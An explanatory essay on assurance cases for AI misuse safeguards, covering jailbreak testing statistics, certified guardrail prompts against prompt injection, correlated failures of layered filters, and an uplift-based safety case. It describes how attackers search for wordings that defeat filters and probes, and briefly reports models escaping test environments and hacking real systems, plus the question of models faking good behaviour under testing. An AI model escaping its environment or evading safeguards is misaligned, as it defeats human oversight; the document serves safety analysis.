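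One vulnerability in 198,000 attempts is not a missed-attack rate, because most attempts are trial and error and an attacker can reuse a successful strategy as often as they like. With so small a count, the result favours the new system but doesn't settle whether it is better. At the first generation's rate, 198,000 attempts would turn up 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, but one or none about 12% of the time if the attempts were independent.

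Test results also depend on who is attacking. On the two-stage system without the probe, the paid testers found no strategy that worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the programme found some with substantial effort and automated tools. A claim based on such tests therefore has to state the attackers' skill and resources.

An attack that the filters miss may still produce a poor answer. One jailbreak method lowered a Claude model's score on a test of advanced science from 74% to 32%, and another lowered it to 49%. Cunningham and colleagues are not very reassured by this, because the difference between the two methods suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the quality of answers less.

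None of these figures covers traffic that doesn't pass through the filters. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) reports that such traffic continued for 11 months. An assurance case needs a separate claim that every exchange goes through the filters, just as a case about a plant's firewall needs a claim that there is no other way in.

### Ten attacks in a million requests

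Suppose a chatbot receives a million requests, of which ten are attacks. Its filter misses 5% of attacks and blocks 0.5% of legitimate requests. The expected numbers are:

| | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks | 9.5 | 0.5 |
| Legitimate requests | 5,000 | 994,990 |

About 99.8% of the blocked requests are legitimate because attacks are so rare. The odds that a request is an attack start at 1 to 99,999. A block is strong evidence of an attack, with a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.005, or 190, but it raises those odds only to about 1 to 526. Cutting the false-block rate from 0.5% to 0.05% would still leave 98% of blocked requests legitimate.

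But if the same filter were tested on equal numbers of attacks and legitimate requests, 99.5% of the requests it blocked would be attacks. Overall accuracy is also misleading. On the million requests, this filter is right 99.5% of the time, while a filter that let everything through would be right 99.999% of the time and miss all ten attacks.

A block is therefore a poor reason to take action against a user. *SAGE* (Eslamimehr, 2026), a proposed design for layered safeguards, separates refusing an answer from taking action against a person, and requires corroboration and human review for the second. The risk of harm from half a missed attack per million requests depends on who the attackers are and what they could do with an answer.

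### Certifying a limit on missed attacks

*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) treats the trade-off between missed attacks and false blocks as a constrained optimization problem. The operator sets a limit α on the missed-attack rate, and the method searches for the filter that passes the most legitimate requests within that limit.

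Their filter is a general-purpose language model with written instructions to answer "block" or "allow". It gives no score whose threshold they could adjust, so they vary the instructions instead. The simpler of their two methods works as follows:

1. Divide labelled attacks and legitimate requests at random into training, certification and test sets.
2. Use only the training set to write 20 candidate sets of instructions.
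3. Run each candidate on the attacks in the certification set and count how many it misses.
4. From this count, calculate an upper limit on the candidate's true missed-attack rate, with at most a 0.5% chance that the limit is too low.
5. Keep the candidates whose upper limit is no higher than α.
6. Choose the one that passes the most legitimate requests in the certification set. If no candidate is left, return nothing.

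Step 4 uses the Clopper–Pearson bound, the highest missed-attack rate at which so few misses would still have a 0.5% chance of occurring. For a candidate that misses none of m attacks, the bound b satisfies

(1 − b)^m = 0.005.

Certifying a limit of 10% therefore takes 51 attacks without a miss. With 200 attacks, the candidate may miss up to nine, an observed rate of 4.5%.

The 0.5% is a total allowed chance of error of 10%, divided equally among the 20 candidates. This division, called the Bonferroni correction, is needed because the best-looking of many candidates may just have been lucky. The 20 chances of error add up to at most 10%, so there is at least a 90% chance that all 20 limits are correct. If they are, any candidate that survives step 5 is within α, whichever one the method chooses. A single candidate would have needed only 22 attacks without a miss.

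The 90% applies to the method, not to a particular certificate, and a run that returns nothing counts as a success. If all 20 candidates miss too many attacks, the method will return nothing at least 90% of the time, but every certificate it does issue will be wrong. An assessor therefore needs a prior for how often candidates are good enough before stating a confidence in one certified filter.

Legitimate users get a much weaker guarantee. The chosen filter's true pass rate is within ε of the best certified candidate's, where

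ε = √(2 ln(2N/δ) / b).

Here N is the number of candidates, b is the number of legitimate requests in the certification set, and δ is an additional allowance for error. With 20 candidates, 200 legitimate requests and δ at 10%, ε is 24 percentage points. Reducing ε to one percentage point would take about 120,000 requests. Even the best certified candidate may block many legitimate requests, and Jawad and colleagues leave open the problem of controlling both rates at once.

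The second method, CRISP, is used when none of the original candidates is good enough. Over 20 rounds, a language model rewrites the instructions to correct mistakes seen in the training set. If the search could use the certification set freely, it would start to overfit to that set. CRISP therefore releases only limited information about each check and stops when its allowance runs out, which preserves the guarantee on missed attacks.

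One of the four test collections, BIPIA, contains prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material that the model reads. With the language model gpt-5.4-mini as the filter, the results on separate test data were:

| Instructions | Attacks missed | Legitimate items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Original, not optimised | 38% | 7% |
| Optimised for average performance (GEPA) | 40% | 5% |
| CRISP, α = 10% | 1% | 22% |
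| CRISP, α = 20% | 14% | 15% |
| CRISP, α = 30% | 18% | 11% |

Every certified filter in the study stayed within its limit on the test data. CRISP certified filters in all 12 prompt-injection settings, and the simpler method did so in eight. The false-block rates were measured on legitimate items from a benchmark, so they are not comparable with Anthropic's figure of 0.05% of everyday traffic. Even so, an operator could hardly accept rates this high in normal use.

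### When attackers leave the sample

The guarantee assumes that future attacks are independent draws from the same source as the certification sample. Arce, Naveiro and Ríos Insua (2025) note in *A unified Bayesian framework for adversarial robustness* that adversaries break this assumption by manipulating their inputs. Jawad and colleagues state that their certificate does not cover attackers who adapt, and that a change in the users or the underlying model can also invalidate it.

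Suppose 95% of the sampled attacks are of a common kind and 5% are of a rare kind, and the filter misses 2% of the common attacks and 60% of the rare ones. The overall missed-attack rate is 4.9%. If attackers notice and all switch to the rare kind, the rate rises to 60%, even though the filter has not changed and the certificate was correct for the sample. In a reactor, by contrast, a shutdown system that handles pump faults badly does not make those faults more common.

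An attacker can also try again. Jawad and colleagues allowed up to 100 queries per attack and counted the attack as missed if any query got through. One set of instructions optimised for average performance missed 80% of attacks by the fortieth query, while a CRISP filter certified at 10% never missed more than 7%. This result is encouraging, but the guarantee does not cover it. However, in the main tests with the same underlying model and limit, the CRISP filter blocked 42% of legitimate items.

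### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

If any of several filters can block a request, an attack has to get past all of them. Three layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, if they failed independently. Eslamimehr shows how much depends on that assumption:

| What the assessor assumes | Most attacks that all three could miss |
|---|---|
| The layers fail independently | 0.1% |
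| They do, except that a shared weakness defeats all three 2% of the time | 2.1% |
| Nothing about how their failures are related | 10% |

The middle figure is

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.1³ = 2.1%.

The layers might share a weakness because their developers trained them on the same data, built them from the same model or followed a policy that omits some subject. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would lower the total only to 2.01%, whereas halving the weakness would lower it to 1.1%. Faults common to two reactor channels set a similar lower limit on the chance that both fail. With a filter, however, the 2% may rise, because an attacker who finds the weakness can use it every time.

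Smaller overlaps matter too. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their misses have a correlation of 0.2, together they miss 2.8%, instead of the 1% expected if the misses were independent.

The combined error rates also depend on how the layers are connected. In Anthropic's two-stage system, an exchange that the probe does not flag never reaches the second classifier, so the second classifier cannot catch attacks that the probe misses. In a simplified version, the stages make errors independently and a request is blocked only if both flag it. If the stages miss 2% and 4% of attacks, the whole system misses 5.9%. If they wrongly flag 5% and 1% of legitimate requests, the system blocks only 0.05% of them. This design saves computing and blocks fewer legitimate requests than either stage would alone, but it also misses more attacks.

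Different kinds of filter should overlap less than filters of the same kind. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of the probe and a separate classifier were less correlated than those of two separate classifiers. Averaging the probe's score with the classifier's stopped more recorded attacks than using either score alone.

### Seven safeguards under attack

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (August 2026), Alotaibi and Ahmed directly measured how much the failures of different safeguards overlap. They put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small open model. They chose it for its weak safety training, because overlapping failures can be measured only if the safeguards sometimes fail.

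For each of 100 harmful requests, an automated search looked for a wording that would defeat one safeguard. It started from wordings that had worked on the unprotected model and could check new ones against the safeguard. Three independent runs gave 300 attempts per safeguard, and another language model graded the answers. The study also counted refusals of 100 harmless requests, including refusals by Vicuna itself.

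| Safeguard | Attack success | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 8% |
| Added instructions that encourage refusal | 0.75 | 39% |
| Probe of an early layer of the model | 0.75 | 15% |
| Check for unusual text | 0.74 | 8% |
| Probe of a middle layer | 0.73 | 26% |
| Check for improbable text | 0.72 | 8% |
| Vote over altered copies of the request | 0.65 | 20% |
| Guard model | 0.03 | 26% |

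The guard model, a separate language model trained to classify requests and answers, accounted for nearly all of the reduction in attack success. The vote helped a little, and the other five safeguards had no measurable effect.

The grader refused to grade 240 of 8,003 answers, mostly from successful attacks. A second grader classified 167 of the 240 as harmful. Counting the refusals as failed attacks would have understated attack success by 7 to 9 percentage points for the affected safeguards. A grader with safety training can therefore make a filter look better than it is if its refusals are counted this way.

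The guard model's 0.03 also applied to only one kind of attacker. In a second search, a language model read each reply and rewrote its request. This search tried about a thirtieth as many wordings as the first search and succeeded only 22% of the time with no safeguard, but it still succeeded 19% of the time against the guard model. An assessor who had seen only the first search would have been far too confident in the guard.

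Combining all seven safeguards brought attack success to 0.02, which is not measurably better than the guard alone. But the full stack refused 83% of the harmless requests, compared with 26% for the guard. When the layers were tested separately, 60% of these requests were refused by at least one layer. The other 23 percentage points came from interactions, because some layers change the request or the answer that other layers see. On another set of 400 harmless requests, the stack refused 398.

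Testing the layers separately also underestimated missed attacks. Without the guard, the requests that each of the six remaining layers had missed in separate tests suggested an attack success rate of 0.47, but attacks on the assembled stack succeeded at a rate of 0.57. Testing single layers can identify those that do nothing, but claims about the whole stack require testing the layers together.

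Alotaibi and Ahmed found that the safeguards' failures were correlated, but found no evidence that any two safeguards shared a special weakness. No pair agreed measurably more than two independent runs of the attack on the unprotected model. Most of the correlation arose because some harmful requests were easier to get answered than others, much as some demands are hard for both channels of a reactor's shutdown system. Multiplying the layers' miss rates would therefore still give the wrong combined miss rate.

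The middle-layer probe blocked 89% of plainly worded harmful requests and none of the optimised ones. This seems to conflict with Anthropic's view that a model's internal signals are much harder to manipulate than its answers. One possible reason is that the search in this study could test every wording against the probe. If so, evidence from Anthropic's testers would apply only while attackers cannot run the probe themselves, and the argument would need another sideclaim that they cannot. The study also used small, old models and single requests, so its exact rates are weak evidence about current commercial systems.

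### What an impossibility proof leaves open

A filter can enforce some rules perfectly, such as a list of banned phrases. In their November report, *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) ask which rules have this property. They call a policy decidable if an algorithm can determine, for every possible text, whether the policy forbids it.

Whether a program violates a ban on performing a harmful action is undecidable. For any computation, one can write a program that runs it first and performs the harmful action only if it finishes. An algorithm that always recognised harmful programs could therefore determine whether any computation finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

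Amer and colleagues prove that a language model able to produce every finite text can have a perfect filter when its policy is decidable, and only then. Under an undecidable policy, any filter misjudges infinitely many texts, so one that blocks all the forbidden texts must also block infinitely many permitted ones. If a filter made only finitely many mistakes, correcting each one would in principle produce an algorithm that decides the policy, which is impossible.

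The theorem sets no minimum for a measured error rate, so it does not prevent Anthropic's 0.05% from falling further. Infinitely many texts can have a tiny total probability, for example if they are all extremely long. For any policy and any fixed distribution of outputs, there is a filter that blocks every forbidden text and has as small a chance as desired of blocking a permitted one. However, no general algorithm can construct such filters for an undecidable policy.

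The theorem also does not apply to a model whose answers have a maximum length. Such a model has a finite number of possible answers, so a perfect filter exists in principle as a table of verdicts, although the table could be far too large to build. A filter that makes no mistakes in a test does not refute the theorem, because no test covers every possible text.

A low average error rate gives little protection against someone who looks for the exceptions. Amer and colleagues therefore recommend setting a tolerated error rate for a stated use and a stated adversary, instead of requiring that a system "never" produce some kind of content. For example, a chatbot's operator might claim that its filter blocks at most 0.1% of legitimate requests in ordinary traffic, and that expert testers with automated tools find no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours.

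Exact enforcement is sometimes possible later, when the chatbot acts. If a chatbot can make payments, a monitor can stop every payment above a set amount, provided it sees each payment and can intervene. It does not have to predict from a request what the chatbot will do. But if the harm lies in what a message tells its reader, the monitor has to judge the message before delivering it, which is again hard to do without error.

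## Misuse safeguards on an AI assistant: from attackers' effort to risk

Attackers can usually try again when a filter blocks them, so the harm a developer should expect depends on the filter's missed-attack rate, how long attackers need to get past the safeguards, and how many give up first. Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) build a safety case on this idea for a hypothetical developer in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. The team includes researchers from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models.

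According to *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), developers had until then relied largely on the argument that their models were not capable enough to be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues start with a case where that argument fails, because tests have shown that the assistant would give an attacker meaningful help if it had no safeguards. The developer therefore has to show that the safeguards keep the risk acceptably low.

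### The claim, the attacker and the safeguards

The top claim is that the assistant does not increase a given class of risks above a threshold T. Risk here means expected harm, such as deaths or financial damage in a year.

The attackers are novices, people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend. An attempt means that a novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm by one specified route, called a pathway. Skilled or well-funded attackers are outside the threat model, so the developer needs a separate claim that the assistant would not help them enough to matter.

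The hypothetical developer uses six kinds of protection:

- The assistant's training teaches it to refuse harmful requests.
- Filters block harmful requests and answers, and log each incident.
- Identity checks make it hard for a banned user to open a new account.
- Repeated suspicious requests lead to a suspension, a warning and then a ban. Staff review the worst cases and report them to the authorities.
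- The developer pays people who report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on black markets if the price falls to what a novice might pay.
- Every 24 hours the developer retrains the assistant and the filters on newly found jailbreaks, which is called patching.

The argument then divides into claims about the threat, the evaluation and the developer's conduct. Clymer and colleagues call an estimate conservative if its errors overstate the risk.

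| Claim | Support offered |
|---|---|
| Only novices using this pathway could push the added risk above T. | Experts' reading of tests of the assistant's abilities |
| The main test of the safeguards is conservative. | Four subclaims, about the test requests, the tested safeguards, the testers and the model's behaviour |
| The estimated cost of bans to attackers is conservative. | A separate test, adjusted by experts for illegal tactics |
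| The model that turns effort into risk is conservative. | Expert assessment |
| The same model bounds the risk over the next month or more if the safeguards suddenly fail. | Expert assessment |
| The forecast risk for the next month is below T. | The model's result |
| The developer corrects a dangerous deployment within a month. | Company policy |
| The safeguards stay in place. | Company policy, and a judgement that no outsider is likely to be willing and able to remove them |

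### Measuring effort

Experts on the threat write a set of harmful requests representing the steps of the pathway. They keep the set from the team that builds the safeguards, so that nobody can tune the safeguards to the test. A red team, people paid to attack the system, then tries to get the requests answered. Its members may reword or split up requests and start with the easiest ones. They may also use anything a novice could find or buy, including jailbreaks sold elsewhere.

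Each member's result is an effort curve, which relates time spent evading safeguards to the number of requests fulfilled. The developer combines and extrapolates these curves.

The developer doesn't ban testers during the test, because a tester without an account would find nothing. Instead, it tells testers when they would have been banned and adds the time needed to get a new account to their recorded time. A second red team measures this extra time by trying to get around the identity checks. Suppose a tester gets ten requests answered in 60 hours and would have been banned twice, and the second team finds that a new account takes 20 hours to get. The developer then plots ten requests at 100 hours on the curve.

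Patching needs a different adjustment, because a tester with a universal jailbreak, one that works on any request, could get the whole set answered before the next daily patch. Experts judge that a real novice could use at most three answers a day, because the rest of the work takes time. During the test, the developer therefore patches after three fulfilled requests or 24 hours, whichever comes first. This is fair only if the experts are right, since a novice who could use 20 answers a day, or save them for later, would get more from each jailbreak than the test allows.

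To motivate the testers, the developer pays contractors a flat wage plus a bonus for raising the measured risk, and drops those who perform much worse than the others. None may hold shares in the company, since a shareholder might prefer the release to go ahead. One subclaim is that testers are more competent on average than novices. But novices can use jailbreaks published by skilled strangers, much as an expert can publish a way to extract a car's key for others to use. The red team therefore keeps working after release and monitors the places where jailbreaks appear.

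### From effort to expected harm

Clymer and colleagues convert the effort curve into expected harm with an "uplift model". Uplift is the extra risk that the assistant adds to what would exist without it. The model uses these quantities:

- a is the expected number of attempts a year.
- D is the expected damage from a successful attempt.
- f(t) is the distribution of the time t that novices are willing to spend.
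- p(t) is the probability that an attempt of length t succeeds. It has three versions: p_none with no assistant, p_pre with an unprotected one and p_post with a protected one.

The risks with no assistant and with a protected one are

R_none = a × D × ∫ p_none(t) f(t) dt

R_post = a × D × ∫ p_post(t) f(t) dt

and the uplift is U = R_post − R_none. Each integral is an average success rate, weighted by how long novices persist.

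The effort curve enters through p_post. Let Q be the number of useful requests a novice makes per day with an unprotected assistant, and E(r) the time needed to evade the safeguards for r requests. Then

p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q).

In other words, a novice makes the same progress as before but reaches each point later, by the time spent on evasion.

In an invented example, a novice makes one useful request a day, and each takes two further days to get past the safeguards. Everything therefore takes three times as long, and a novice with a protected assistant is only as far along after 60 days as one with an unprotected assistant after 20. Suppose 80% of novices give up after 60 days and 20% after 180:

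| Length of attempt | Share of novices | Success with no assistant | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 days | 80% | 0.5% | 3.5% | 1% |
| 180 days | 20% | 3% | 11% | 3.5% |
| Weighted average | | 1% | 5% | 1.5% |

If attackers make ten attempts a year and each success causes 100 units of damage, the expected harm is 10 units a year with no assistant, 50 with an unprotected one and 15 with a protected one. The unprotected assistant adds 40 units and the protected one adds 5, so the safeguards remove seven-eighths of the uplift. If T is 15 units of added harm, the developer may release the protected assistant but not the unprotected one.

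The paper's equation for the risk with no assistant contains a misprint. It uses p_pre, the curve for the unprotected assistant, where the definitions call for p_none. As printed, the equation would give an uplift of 15 − 50 = −35 units. Any safeguard that slowed attackers would then appear to make the world safer than having no assistant.

Even with the right curve, the uplift is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If the success rate could be 0.5% to 1.5% with no assistant and 1% to 2% with a protected one, the uplift could be anywhere from −5 to 15 units. Measuring the baseline better would help as much as testing the safeguards better. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes how researchers can measure it with human uplift trials, which compare people who have access to a model with a control group who do not. But *Evaluating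 Human-AI Safety* (2026) finds that red-team reports rarely include a baseline for what motivated people could do with conventional tools.

Evasion time also varies between attackers, so the developer has to average their success rates rather than their times. Suppose one novice in ten already has a working jailbreak and succeeds 5% of the time, while the rest succeed 1.5%. The average is then 1.85%, and the uplift rises from five units to 8.5.

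### Six assumptions

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They say that some are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. This is harder for some assumptions than for others.

**The model uses the same number of attempts with and without the assistant.** But a capable assistant might lead more people to try. If it doubled attempts to 20 a year, harm would be 30 units with the protected assistant and 10 without it, so the true uplift would be 20. Entering 20 attempts in the model gives an uplift of only 10, because this also doubles the harm without the assistant. The developer would do better to estimate the number of attempts separately for each case.

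In the example, the assistant affects risk only through the time an attempt takes, but an assistant could also make a successful attempt more damaging. If the damage rose by half, the uplift would be 12.5 units instead of five.

The calculation assumes that attempts are independent. If each attempt's success rate is right, dependence between attempts does not change the expected harm, but it does change the chance of an exceptionally bad year. The larger problem is that novices can share what they learn, which raises the success rates.

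**Success takes at least two weeks.** This excludes pathways where a few answers could quickly cause serious harm. Clymer and colleagues leave such threats as an open problem, because the developer would have no time to respond.

The model assumes that novices make the same requests in the same order as they would without safeguards. A sensible attacker would ask the protected assistant only for what is hard to find elsewhere. In the example, a novice who needed the assistant to answer only 30 of the 60 requests would reach the same point after 120 days instead of 180. Letting the red team choose easy requests does not correct for this, because the easiest requests may not be the most useful. The assumption can also produce a false benefit. If each answer took 20 days to extract, the model would put novices' chance of success at zero and the uplift at −10 units, but real novices would stop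 using the assistant.

**Novices aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain nothing from more.** The developer can make this assumption conservative by choosing a high number. But the number of answered requests is a poor measure of help when the assistant carries out long tasks by itself, because a single request might save weeks of work.

### A month to respond

Safeguards can weaken after release because many more people are looking for ways around them. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the developer test continuously and promise to act within a month if the forecast risk is too high. The developer would normally strengthen the safeguards or, in an extreme case, restrict access to the assistant. The month is an arbitrary stand-in for however long a real developer would need.

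To check whether a month is short enough, they simulate the worst case, in which a universal jailbreak suddenly makes the safeguards useless. The risk rises gradually because novices still have to do the rest of the work. With their example settings, it takes three months to pass the threshold. The pseudo-code in their appendix double-counts the progress a novice made before the jailbreak. This would overstate the later risk, so the error would not make the margin look longer than it is.

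The three-month margin comes from one set of inputs, though, and it depends heavily on how close the risk already is to the threshold. Suppose a jailbreak raises the uplift in the example steadily over a year to 40 units, the level for an unprotected assistant, and T is 15 units.

| Uplift before the jailbreak | Time until it passes 15 units | Time left to notice, if the response takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|
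| 5 units | 104 days | 74 days |
| 12 units | 39 days | 9 days |

Both assistants meet the threshold, but the second leaves the developer only nine days to discover a jailbreak that its users may be keeping secret. The promised month starts only when the developer identifies the problem, so the case also needs a claim about how quickly the red team would find it.

The paper gives two versions of the developer's promise, and only the one in its summary supports the top claim. In the summary, the developer acts within a month of seeing the risk increase towards the threshold. In the full outline, the month begins when the developer identifies risk already above the threshold, so the risk could stay too high for up to a month.

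The simulation also assumes that a jailbreak does not change how many people make attempts or when they start. A widely publicised jailbreak might well lead more people to try. Restricting access stops the assistant from giving further help, but the developer cannot take back answers that novices already have.

### Where the evidence is only judgement

For three claims, the only evidence is expert assessment: that the test requests represent what novices would ask, that the uplift model and its inputs are conservative, and that the model bounds the risk if the safeguards suddenly fail. The time it takes to get requests answered is measured, but estimating harm from that time depends mostly on these three claims. The claim that no other pathway matters also depends on experts, but they have test results to interpret.

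Expert judgement has some value, but a "conservative" estimate is hard to check when nobody states a range. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) ask several experts for a best estimate and an interval for each quantity, then use repeated simulation to carry the uncertainty through to the result. A developer could do the same with the uplift model. This would show how much the experts disagree, but not whether they are right. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm directly linked to AI to validate such models against.

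Some of the other evidence is now dated. One subclaim is that the assistant behaves in tests as it will in use. To support it, Clymer and colleagues argue that the assistant cannot cause large-scale harm on its own, and that language models do not seem able to fake good behaviour reliably enough to survive safety testing. They were judging the models of early 2025. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that models from several companies escaped their test environments in the summer of 2026 and in some cases hacked into real systems. A developer making the same argument now would need new evidence.

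The claim that the safeguards stay in place also has obvious defeaters. A thief who copied the model could run it without filters, and a company can leave its own filters off, as Anthropic did for 11 months on its contractors' chats.

### No claim about legitimate users

The published outline has no claim about legitimate users. A developer could satisfy all of it with an assistant that refused every question about science and banned users who asked a second time. Clymer and colleagues warn that overly conservative evaluations might burden AI companies unnecessarily, and an appendix suggests giving verified researchers access to abilities that other users cannot have, but neither point is a claim in the argument.

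The omission matters because the safeguards interact. A false block normally deprives a user of one answer, but here repeated false blocks can lead to a ban. The identity checks that keep attackers from returning also keep out users banned by mistake. If the developer wrongly banned one in 1,000 of a million legitimate users, 1,000 people would lose access, compared with ten attackers a year in the example.

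*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) gives example requirements for a satellite system that detects wildfires. The system must find 95% of the active fires in the images it collects. It must also raise no more false alarms than an existing service, which averages 52 a month, because a false alarm can send firefighters away from a real fire. A misuse case could similarly limit refused requests and mistaken bans, with separate limits for the researchers whose work most resembles an attack, and set a deadline for deciding appeals.

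Such limits would also constrain the response to a new jailbreak. A developer that tightened its filters within a month might meet the risk threshold but break its promise to users. The case should identify that possible conflict in advance.

### Objections from safety engineers

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, criticise safety cases for advanced AI, including this one, from the viewpoint of older safety-critical industries. They mainly object that these cases begin too late. In aerospace, engineers start the safety case during design and maintain it until the system goes out of service. An aircraft is safe because of decisions made throughout its development, and flight tests are only part of the evidence. AI developers tend to start the case with a finished model and argue that tests found nothing unacceptable.

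An argument about an AI assistant could start earlier, by asking whether the assistant needs the dangerous knowledge at all. Feakins and colleagues follow the usual order in safety engineering: eliminate a hazard if possible, and only then reduce its risk. Clymer and colleagues discuss elimination only in an appendix. They say it is unclear how well removing harmful training data works, partly because much dangerous knowledge also has legitimate uses. They also say that attackers can get around current methods of making a trained model forget.

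There are two good replies. First, the misuse case continues after release, because it includes continuous testing, patching and the response deadline. Second, careful development cannot replace attacks on the finished system, because an assistant, like a car's gateway, can have a hidden flaw even if its developers followed a good process. However, neither reply answers the point about design, because a case that begins with a finished model gives nobody a reason to choose a less dangerous one.

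Feakins and colleagues also warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. Habli and colleagues note that the review of the loss of a British Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006 highlighted this danger. The misuse case guards against it to some extent, because the red team earns more by finding problems and its results can force the developer to restrict access. But the rule against holding shares applies only to the red team. The experts who choose the requests, the success curves and the number of attempts could all work for the company that wants to release the assistant.

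A fixed threshold also doesn't require developers to reduce risk further once they are below it. If the threshold is 15 units, a developer with an uplift of 14 would pass even if a cheap measure could bring the uplift down to five. British safety regulation, by contrast, asks for risks to be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them further unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Clymer and colleagues expect developers to make such improvements, but they say so in a footnote rather than in a claim.

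Habli and colleagues make a broader argument, which they call balanced, integrated and grounded (BIG). They object that most safety cases for advanced AI look at a model's capabilities in isolation, although safety depends on the setting in which people use the system. A general-purpose model causes harm only when someone has the motive and resources to use its answers. The objection applies only partly to the misuse case, since the uplift model includes the number of attackers, their persistence and the damage they do. The demand for balance is harder to answer, because Habli and colleagues want a safety case to justify how benefits, remaining risks and restrictions fall on different groups, which is impossible if the case leaves out legitimate users.

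Feakins and colleagues concede that there is little robust evidence that safety cases work, and that industries have adopted them largely because they seem sensible. Departing from established practice therefore does not prove that a case is weak. Their stronger argument is that an earlier AI safety case places evidence directly under a claim with no reasoning to connect the two. The misuse case does the same wherever its only support is the words "expert assessment".

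### What developers have done

AISI has tried to standardise the evaluation of safeguards. Its *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*, written with input from developers, sets out a five-step plan, which Clymer and colleagues follow. They define the attacker and the harm to prevent, describe the safeguards, gather and assess evidence in two steps, and combine the results in a safety case. In *Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, AISI presents their case as one possible approach and expects developers to adapt it.

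Companies have adopted the idea of a safety case more readily than numerical estimates of risk. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their safety frameworks, and Habli and colleagues note that Anthropic has published preliminary examples. But Murray and colleagues found that companies' frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do, not for the resulting risk. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company 11% for risk modelling because the company did not set out the steps by which a model's help could lead to harm. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse*, from the research organisation GovAI, states that there is still no agreed way to judge whether safeguards are effective or to compare them between companies.

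Anthropic also publishes long reports on the risks of its models. These can contain much of the evidence that a safety case needs, but outsiders cannot tell what is missing. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) quotes Anthropic's chief executive as conceding that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". According to CyberScoop, Anthropic has since given outside evaluators, including the testing organisation METR, access to its models similar to what its employees have. People with such access could check the claims that a red team cannot, such as the claim that every conversation passes through the filters.

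In a November 2026 essay, Amodei disclosed that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models, its most advanced, until it could improve its misuse filters. CyberScoop quotes him as writing that the filters were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". He also announced a separate delay of at least six weeks in training Anthropic's next model. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the training delay was meant to improve security and alignment and that no incident had prompted it.

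Under the uplift model, safeguards that are good enough for one assistant may not be good enough for the next. Suppose a more capable assistant doubles a novice's chance of success at every point on the unprotected curve, while the safeguards take as long to evade as before. In the example, the protected success rate rises from 1.5% to 3% and the uplift rises from five units to 20, which is above the threshold of 15. The developer would have to improve the safeguards or hold back the release.

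Anthropic's decision therefore fits the rule of releasing an assistant only if its estimated risk is below the threshold. It also shows that a company will sometimes accept a commercial cost to meet its own standard. But Amodei's explanation includes neither a numerical threshold nor a measured result, so outsiders cannot tell how far the filters fell short or what improvement would justify ending the pause.

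## A plan to withdraw a dangerous AI system: combining confidence in separate claims

Holding back a release protects only against dangers that a developer can find beforehand. Nobody can test whether an AI system would help with a kind of cyberattack that does not exist yet. A developer might instead promise to watch for such attacks after release and withdraw the system if one appears. In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues use such a promise to study how confidence in the parts of an argument combines into confidence in the whole.

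### A week to detect, decide and withdraw

Their argument takes part of an earlier template for AI safety cases and adds invented details. It claims that the developer needs at most seven days to detect a new type of attack and take the AI system offline. Three subclaims support this:

- Detection: monitoring detects every novel cyberattack within one day.
- Revision: the developer updates the safety case within five days of detecting a novel attack.
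- Removal: the developer takes the system offline within one day of the top safety claim becoming false.

The sideclaim for this part of the argument is that each step starts as soon as the previous one ends. Otherwise, the total would exceed seven days. If the revised safety case waited three days for an executive's signature, every step could meet its own deadline and the system would still be online after a week.

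Barrett and colleagues raise two defeaters. The first is that some past attacks went undetected for many weeks, which casts doubt on the first subclaim. The second is evidence that executives under pressure to keep a system online do not follow shutdown procedures. The developer has tested its emergency procedure successfully, but a test costs the company far less than a real withdrawal, so the test may not represent real conditions.

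Another branch of the argument is meant to show that an attack can do only limited harm in the meantime. The reasoning is that no past novel attack caused losses above $1 billion in the seven days after its detection, so an AI-enabled attack won't either. But the plan's seven days include time before detection, so the historical claim doesn't cover damage that builds up unnoticed. It also doesn't cover harm that isn't financial.

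The five days for revision also protect legitimate users. Most new attacks will have nothing to do with this AI system, and withdrawing it after each one would be a false block affecting every customer. The argument has no claim about needless withdrawals, although they could also weaken the plan's protection, because executives who have already withdrawn a system needlessly may well hesitate to do it again.

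### Where the numbers come from

To show how the calculation works, Barrett and colleagues assumed a confidence for each item of evidence and for the sideclaim that makes it relevant:

| Subclaim | Confidence given the evidence | Confidence in its sideclaim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| Revision | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| Removal | 80% | 70% | 56% |

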